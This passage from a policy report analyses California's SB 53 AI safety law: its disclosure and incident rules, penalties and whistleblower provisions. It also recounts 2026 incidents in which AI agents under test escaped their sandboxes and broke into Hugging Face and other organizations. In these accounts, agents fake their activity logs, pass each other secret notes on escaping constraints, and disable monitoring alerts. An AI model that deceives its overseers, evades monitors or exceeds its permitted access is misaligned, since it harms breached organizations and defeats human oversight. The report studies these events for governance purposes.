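| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Anyone, with redactions |
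| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At each new release | Anyone, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, and other officials if it forwards the report |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Staff of the office with a specific need to know |
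| Anonymized incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from January 2027 | Legislature and governor |

Californians can normally request state records under the California Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from employees. The legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason makes sense for a report about an unfixed security flaw, but it is weaker for a summary that is several years old. The exemption has no end date. Even the OCC has proposed normally releasing bank examination findings on request after 25 years.

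Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies file at all. At an August 2026 hearing where state officials discussed the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by Mission Local. Only the state knows whether a company has sent its internal-use summaries, although anyone can check whether it has published a framework. The office could help by publishing the date of each filing, which would reveal nothing about the contents.

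Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in confidence, through a portal linked from Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. That discretion protects a small staff from a flood of complaints, but it could also lead the office to miss a warning from a company attacked by an AI agent.

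### How trade secrets limit each reader

Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Suppose a company redacted part of its framework and left the note "threshold for restricting internal use removed, because it would reveal how our models perform". Readers would learn that a threshold exists but could not check whether the company had crossed it. SB 53 does not require any official to approve a redaction, and it does not specify who may ask for the original text. The attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit, which is one reason the five-year rule matters.

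The law allows these redactions only in published documents, so a company cannot use the same provision to remove trade secrets from what it sends to the state. But the company writes the internal-use summary itself and can leave out sensitive details.

The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they can still share a report after weighing those risks.

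The provision on forwarding does not mention internal-use summaries, and a separate provision requires the office to restrict them to its staff who need to know. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find such limits in state laws confusing. They think assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and note that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle such matters alone.

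The rule for the annual report is stricter. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce a report each year with anonymized and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, however useful the information. For example, suppose two companies' AI agents found the same way to disable a monitor, and both companies treated the monitor's design as a trade secret. Officials could weigh the risks and forward both incident reports to a federal agency, but they might have to leave the shared weakness out of the annual report.

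The office's reports may contain little, because incidents from so few companies are hard to anonymize. The law requires the office to send the reports to the legislature and the governor but does not expressly require it to publish them. The reports do not cover internal-use summaries.

### Penalties and reports from employees

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to file or publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty provision does not cover them.

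A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. If a company skipped four quarterly summaries and a court counted each as a separate violation, the company would owe at most $4 million. Gallagher argues that such sums do little to deter companies of this size. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might deter them more, but only if the attorney general learns of the violation.

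SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The provision does not protect them if they go to journalists.

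If an employee sues and shows that retaliation contributed to an action such as a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. The attorney general will produce a separate anonymized annual report on employees' disclosures, also from January 2027 and with the same ban on information that would compromise trade secrets.

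The whistleblower chapter has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers foundation models (general-purpose models) of any size, not just those above the computing threshold. It also covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) that damages property, while the reporting rules cover such access only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the wider definition, more employees count as covered, but companies do not have to report any additional incidents.

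### The four definitions and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test answers. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on July 21. If the attack was a critical safety incident, the company had to report it to California by early August.

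| Kind of critical safety incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Limited financial harm, and no reported death or injury |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Probably a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but no reported death or injury |
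| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but neither remark explains how the office applied the provision on deception, the only one in real doubt.

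Arnold and Llerena examined that provision in July and found every element uncertain. On deception, they noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

In late August, about two weeks after Snow testified, an independent report by METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a letter from state attorneys general, had already quoted press reports of earlier warning signs, including an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. The notes came before the July attack and may belong to a separate incident, but the faked logs make it much easier to argue that the agents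 deceived their developer.

OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply. Some accounts, however, treat the fact that it was an evaluation as decisive. In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

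The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider an attack with limited costs and no injuries too remote from the mass harm in the definition. But the definition specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the July attack involved both. The provision also requires only that the behavior demonstrated a greater risk, so the harm itself need not have occurred.

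The law does not define how large an increase in risk must be to count as material. Suppose an expert thought the attack raised the yearly chance of a billion-dollar AI incident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The risk would be ten times as high but still small, so two careful lawyers could disagree about whether it had "materially increased". Given the evidence available since August, the case for requiring a report looks stronger than the state's brief answers suggest, though it is far from certain.

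According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company first investigates possible incidents itself and then analyzes whether it has to report them. Unless somebody else alerts the state, officials learn only of incidents the company has judged critical. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is circular, because a company or regulator may need a thorough investigation to know whether a model deceived anyone, but incident reports are meant to prompt that investigation.

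A mandatory report might have added little here. OpenAI could have met the four requirements with a one-page report that the public would never have seen, and its voluntary announcement was already more detailed. The Next Web wrote in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and that those did not trigger the law either. But these announcements were voluntary, and KQED noted that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

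### How an outside group used OpenAI's published promises

The law's public disclosure requirements have led to at least one serious challenge to a company's compliance. In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini reported the allegation for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

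The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework, published in May, with the documents the company released alongside its models. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of risk for each category except manipulation. The Midas Project found none of these tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control.

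OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

OpenAI has a more specific defense in its framework, which says the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and does not plainly promise to publish a tier for each model. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory". Nolan and Forlini describe OpenAI as committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework commits it only to appropriate safeguards and does not list them by tier. Publishing a tier would therefore reveal less about Astra's safeguards than the complaint implies.

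But the law requires more than the framework does. A large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, and their results. According to OpenAI's framework, the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for Astra, it should have had a result to summarize. The company might answer that its documents for Astra already cover the subject. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in the Romanian business magazine Capital, reports that they discuss human control and describe a system that monitors for misaligned behavior in real time. A court could reasonably be asked to decide whether that counts as a summary of results.

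The missing tier could matter because Astra may be near the framework's second loss-of-control tier. That tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Readers cannot tell which tier OpenAI assigned to Astra, or whether it assigned one at all.

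This was the Midas Project's second complaint under the law. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher noted that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, and that two outside commentators thought the original wording was clear.

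Although neither complaint shows that OpenAI broke the law, they show that a small group with no special access can find a possible violation by comparing public documents and publicize it while the attorney general decides what to do. The Midas Project could not have done this with the internal-use summaries.

### Proposals to change the law

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has become more critical of the compromise behind it. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, an early version of SB 53 also required yearly audits. But the final law requires companies only to describe how they use outside assessors.

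In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). After the July attack he told KQED that the law was still strong but his work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

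The legislature would have to act to widen the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to widen that definition either.

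OpenAI asked for amendments in August. Companies usually prefer fewer rules, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two proposals from the company:

- Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
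- Developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from circumventing internal security controls.

These would be sensible responses to the July attack, but the quoted wording requires companies to monitor their models without requiring them to report what they find. The monitoring proposal is also limited to harm to other organizations, so it would not cover agents that ignored instructions inside their own company.

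Arnold and Llerena propose broader changes. Companies would have to report model theft or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. Agencies could adjust the reporting rules and investigate serious cases. To limit the burden, companies could include most events in periodic reports and give rapid notice only of the most severe. The periodic reports would probably help more with drift than a lower threshold would.

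On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. "Trust" means letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and "verify" means giving government the power to check their claims. The guide's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the 2025 report that first outlined this approach for California. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

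SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to inspect a company's logs, question its staff or order an audit, all powers that bank examiners routinely have. The state seems to be gaining some expertise, since one of the guide's contributors now works at the office. Two others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows how small the pool of experts is.

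### Which provisions could reveal drift

The state is most likely to notice drift through the internal-use summaries, because companies submit them whether or not anything has gone wrong and because they cover unreleased models. A company's framework must also explain how it manages the risk of models circumventing oversight, so the summaries should address that risk.

The main weakness of these summaries is that the law does not tell companies what to measure. Suppose the share of a company's software changes that no human reviewed rose from 5% at the end of March to 10% in June, 20% in September and 40% in December. The company could accurately describe catastrophic risk as low in all four summaries without mentioning these figures. If it had to include them, an attentive official would probably ask questions by September. If the company had persuaded the state that a yearly schedule was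 reasonable, the official would first see the figure at 40%, with no earlier figures for comparison.

Arnold and Llerena also warn that requiring companies to report their assessments, without setting minimum requirements for those assessments, gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. A company's framework limits this somewhat, because the company must carry out the assessments it promises there. The state could reduce the problem further by asking for the same few counts every quarter, such as unreviewed decisions and overridden instructions, though it would probably need a change in the law to require them.

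The published frameworks could also reveal when an AI company loosens its rules for human review as its agents take on more work, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions. If those rules are in its framework, the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Groups like the Midas Project already look for such changes. A company that keeps its detailed rules in a voluntary policy or an internal manual would not have to announce changes to them under this law.

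Transparency reports can show a trend from one model to the next, such as growing difficulty in monitoring a model's reasoning, but they would rarely show changes in a company's own conduct. Incident reports are the least suited to showing gradual drift, because three of the four definitions of an incident require serious harm and the fourth requires both deception and a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk. If AI agents openly made more and more decisions while managers stopped checking them, that would not meet any of the four definitions.

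Employees could fill part of this gap. Someone who manages safety risks may notice that people approve agents' requests without reading them, but would struggle to call this a "specific and substantial danger" of mass harm. They could more easily report that the company had stopped doing the reviews its framework promises, which violates SB 53 whether or not it has caused any danger. They can report this to the attorney general, who can sue. This works only if the framework clearly promises human review and the company still employs someone whose job is to check.

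## Who discovered the 2026 incidents with AI agents

California's law relies on developers to notice when their AI agents escape human control. In 2026, several developers announced that agents they were testing had escaped control and broken into outside organizations' systems. The dates when different people found out give some idea of who is in a position to notice, though little is on record about any case but one.

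### Who knew, and when

All dates in the table are from 2026. "By" marks the latest date a group could have learned of an incident, usually because it was public by then. A dash means the accounts discussed below don't establish the date.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Victim knew | An authority knew | Public knew | First discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | About July 20 | About July 11 to 13 | By July 16 | July 16 (OpenAI's role: July 21) | Hugging Face |
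| OpenAI agents access Australia's Medicare portal | June | — | — | By November 16 | By November 16 | Unknown |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | By July 30 | — | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic, by its own account |
| Meta model breaches another company | — | By August 6 | — | By August 6 | August 6 | Meta, by its own account |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | — | — | — | — | Press report, which Google then confirmed | Unknown |

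Accounts of the dates in the first row differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 9, while others date the attack to the weekend of July 11. California later described an attack of about two and a half days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR counted agents that attacked over six days. The longer period probably includes activity before the main attack.

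Anthropic's breaches took much longer to become public. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that they happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic announced the breaches on July 30, at least three months after the earliest of these evaluations. Meta announced its own case a week later. It blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an independent company it had hired, according to an Associated Press story on SHOOTonline.

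Anthropic and Meta both said they had found their cases themselves, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. This is some evidence that developers can detect such incidents without help. But both spoke up soon after OpenAI did, and they may have searched their old test records only because of OpenAI's announcement. If so, OpenAI's public statement helped uncover incidents at two other companies. A confidential report to California would have had that effect only if the state had warned the rest of the industry.

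It is less clear who discovered the Australian incident. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The victim, Medicare, is Australia's public health insurance program, so if its staff noticed first, a government authority knew before OpenAI did. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organizations, but that does not establish who noticed first.

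The public learned about the Gemini incident from a press report before Google confirmed it. Journalists usually learn of such incidents from someone else, so an employee, a victim or an outside researcher could have noticed it first.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it had detected the attack earlier that week. Its own AI tools had found signs of the attack in routine security data, and it then used AI to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It had also told law enforcement.

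The Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That would put the first detection on the weekend. Hugging Face also improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its tools may have flagged the attack before anyone acted on it.

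Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system or which model powered it. A victim's records show what happened on its own computers, but little about where an agent came from or what its developer had asked it to do. OpenAI had the records needed to answer those questions, but it did not connect them to Hugging Face until about July 20, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This was 11 days after the agents first got in and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

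Accounts differ on how much OpenAI had noticed by then. According to California, OpenAI claims that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a fuller sequence, based on a presentation OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI had investigated internally and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them and that OpenAI's own agents were responsible for the attack.

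In Willison's version, OpenAI's staff had found part of the problem but did not know how serious it was. This account is somewhat more favorable to the company, because it means its internal checks produced a lead. But the checks did not stop the attack, and OpenAI still needed information from the victim to understand it.

Earlier signs had also appeared. Fortune reported that in May, more than two months before the attack, OpenAI's researchers gave models in training tasks that should have been impossible within the test environment. The agents worked together and left notes for one another in shared files. OpenAI first described this publicly in August. NPR reported that after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

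### What the public accounts added

In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account with contributions from OpenAI, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its July 21 statement about its role. On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis.

METR and Redwood found that the attack was much larger than people had thought. Roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test's scoring worked, whereas early accounts held that they wanted to steal the answers.

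This was an unusually detailed public account of a failure inside an AI company. But Fortune noted that OpenAI had requested the analysis and had asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. They could therefore say very little about the notes from May or any other incident. By choosing the dates, OpenAI largely decided what the outside experts could tell the public, as Anthropic did through redactions to METR's assessment of it.

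OpenAI's report described the attack as an unintended result of "routine testing". California later called it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions can be true, since a company can have good reason to expect a result it doesn't intend.

### The letter from fifteen states

The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter dated August 3. California was not among them. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent, has three main demands:

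- OpenAI should preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about earlier intrusions by its agents and any staff concerns about the safety of its tests.
- It should make sure that no employee suffers for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct.
- It should stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it can show that it controls them.

The attorneys general relied on "public reporting" for their account of the attack, citing articles by Reuters, the BBC and Tom's Hardware and statements from the two companies. At that point they seem to have had no better information than the public did, but they had more power to act on it because they enforce their states' consumer protection and data privacy laws.

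Some of the most relevant facts in the letter came from people who spoke to reporters. They described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. An incident report might not include either fact, but both are more useful than a description of the attack for judging how well a company supervises its agents.

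The letter asked OpenAI to keep documents but not to hand them over, so it gave the states no new information. Such a request is a normal first step before a possible lawsuit.

### California's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, though he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He already had some leverage over the company. According to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. It required an internal company committee to review the safety and security of each model.

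Around October 1, the California Attorney General's Office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The office described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. Some reports date the subpoena to September and others to October.

The California Attorney General's Office was not satisfied with what it received from OpenAI. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, the office described OpenAI's response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. If that is accurate, the office mostly received material OpenAI had written for outsiders, even though it had the power to demand internal records. OpenAI disagrees and said it had engaged "constructively"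 with the office.

A subpoena gives a regulator a right to information, but a company can still answer slowly or incompletely, and the regulator may then have to go to court. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they can look at the files themselves.

### The claim of more than 80 incidents

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found on their own.

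IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state has not published OpenAI's list or explained what counted as a loss of control, so the cases might range from an agent opening a website it was supposed to avoid to the attack on Hugging Face.

California has also described the figure inconsistently. The complaint refers to losses of control during testing, but the attorney general's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The second description is a stronger claim, because an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone's computers.

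In the statements that news outlets quoted, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not dispute the number. Even if most of the cases were minor, the gap between the private and public totals is important because the state learned in confidence that the problem had happened far more often than the public record suggested. Bonta's office said that the company had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. For now, the state has few of the details that would explain the total.

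The public knows the total only because the state put it in a lawsuit. Publishing it could make other developers more guarded, for the reason Prescott gave about banks: being honest with a supervisor is riskier when the supervisor may publish the answer. The risk seems acceptable in an investigation that has reached court. It would be a bigger problem if a state published routine reports, because companies have a lot of discretion over what to put in them.

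### The legal grounds and OpenAI's reply

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on two grounds.

The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. Part of this claim depends on OpenAI's public promises, such as its assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. These promises could not have misled customers if OpenAI had made them only in a confidential report. The Midas Project similarly relied on the company's published framework.

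The second ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. Officials had concluded that the July attack was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, but neither ground requires the state to show that it was.

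California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of customers who saw a misleading statement. In either case, the orders to change its practices would probably matter more to the company.

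Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, and that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

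Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures support his point about other developers. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI also published more about the July attack than SB 53 would have required. The claim of transparency is harder to reconcile with the other incidents, because OpenAI gave the state a much higher total than it had given the public.

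No court has ruled on these allegations. About a week after the filing, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta had defended the suit in his weekly newsletter. The article mentioned no new filing in the case.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Five incidents are too few to show who usually discovers trouble inside a company. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a much larger set of cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They began with lawsuits in which shareholders accused large US companies (those with at least $750 million in assets) of misleading them. They removed suits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for small amounts, which left 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They read the history of each to identify who had brought it to light.

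The shares below cover frauds that someone other than the company's own management exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales count employees in this group.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Others, including short sellers | 23% |

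No single group dominated the discovery of these frauds. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes policing this kind of fraud, exposed only about half as many cases as other regulators. Those regulators often knew a particular industry well, which is an argument for giving AI reports to an agency with technical staff. But all regulators together exposed only a fifth of the frauds, so relying on them alone would be unwise.

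Employees have the best access to information, but speaking up can seriously harm their careers. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Financial rewards appear to encourage reporting. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but does not pay them for coming forward. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR.

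The study includes only frauds that were eventually exposed, so it cannot show who would have caught the rest. The frauds are alleged, and many of the suits ended in settlements rather than a finding of guilt. Crediting one group can also be hard when several contributed, as they did with surgical staplers. The person who exposes a fraud may not be the first to know about it, which is why the table of AI incidents has separate columns for the victim, the authorities and the public.

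Given those limits, the biggest difference between the two tables is the role of victims in discovery. Hugging Face itself discovered the attack on its systems, while shareholders, the main victims of securities fraud, exposed only 3% of cases. This is probably because Hugging Face had its own records of what the agents did, while shareholders depend largely on accounts written by the company they invested in.

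Anyone trying to detect drift from outside would usually be in the shareholder's position. When a company's purchasing agents stop asking managers for approval, no other company sees an intruder in its logs. The evidence stays inside the company, so outsiders see only what it reports or its employees reveal.

No regulator is known to have been the first to discover any of the five AI incidents, so there is no example yet of a regulator noticing such a problem on its own. This does not show that confidential reporting fails, because no agency was receiving regular data about these tests.

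### What test incidents reveal about drift

The incidents provide some evidence about drift but are poor evidence of how common it is, because developers gave the agents unusual tasks under unusual conditions. For the July test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally stop its public models from attempting dangerous cyber activity. An agent that breaks into another company's systems in such a test might behave differently when it orders supplies or reviews software.

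As with the aviation reports, the count of incidents is hard to interpret without a total to compare it with, in this case the number of tests. If OpenAI lost control 80 times in 1,000 test runs, the rate was 8%. If it ran 10 million, the rate was one in 125,000. The dates matter too. Forty cases in each half of a year would suggest a steady problem, while ten in the first half and seventy in the second would suggest a worsening one, unless the company had started to look harder or run more tests. The state has not published the number of tests or the dates of most of the incidents.

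The incidents are better evidence about whether developers notice when agents act against their wishes. OpenAI had the records and good reason to watch a test of hacking ability closely, but it still took 11 days to realize what hundreds of its agents had done. A slow decline in the number of decisions a company's managers review would probably be even harder to notice. The comparison is not exact, because some companies, such as Anthropic with its automated monitor, seem to watch their everyday agents more closely than OpenAI watched this test.

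The notes from May resemble drift more than the July attack does. Agents that pass messages to one another on a single difficult task may just look clever, but when they do it again two months later on an unauthorized message board, it is a warning sign. Seeing it required comparing the two episodes, which would have been difficult for an outsider who learned about the first only in August. An official receiving regular reports, or an outside evaluator working inside the company, would have had a better chance if OpenAI had recorded the notes and thought them worth mentioning.

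One disclosure concerned agents at work rather than in tests. In early October, according to the Associated Press's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The company discovered this itself, and it is hard to see how anyone outside could have. The disclosure also gives regulators and the public another reason to distrust a falling count of alerts, since agents may have turned the alerts off. An auditor would have to test the monitor directly, for instance by staging a violation to see whether it raises an alarm.

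## The European Union, New York and Illinois: fuller files for officials and auditors

Testing a monitor with a staged violation requires access to a company's systems, and California's frontier AI law gives no outsider that access. The European Union collects longer files from developers than California does and can test models itself. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, who will see material that state officials do not. New York's approach is closer to California's, but its reports will go to an agency that already supervises banks.

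### One model's file in Europe

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. The Act sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

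The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the details. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers of models with systemic risk should document and report. The Code binds only companies that sign it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that other companies must still meet the Act's duties but can show compliance in their own way. The news site Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

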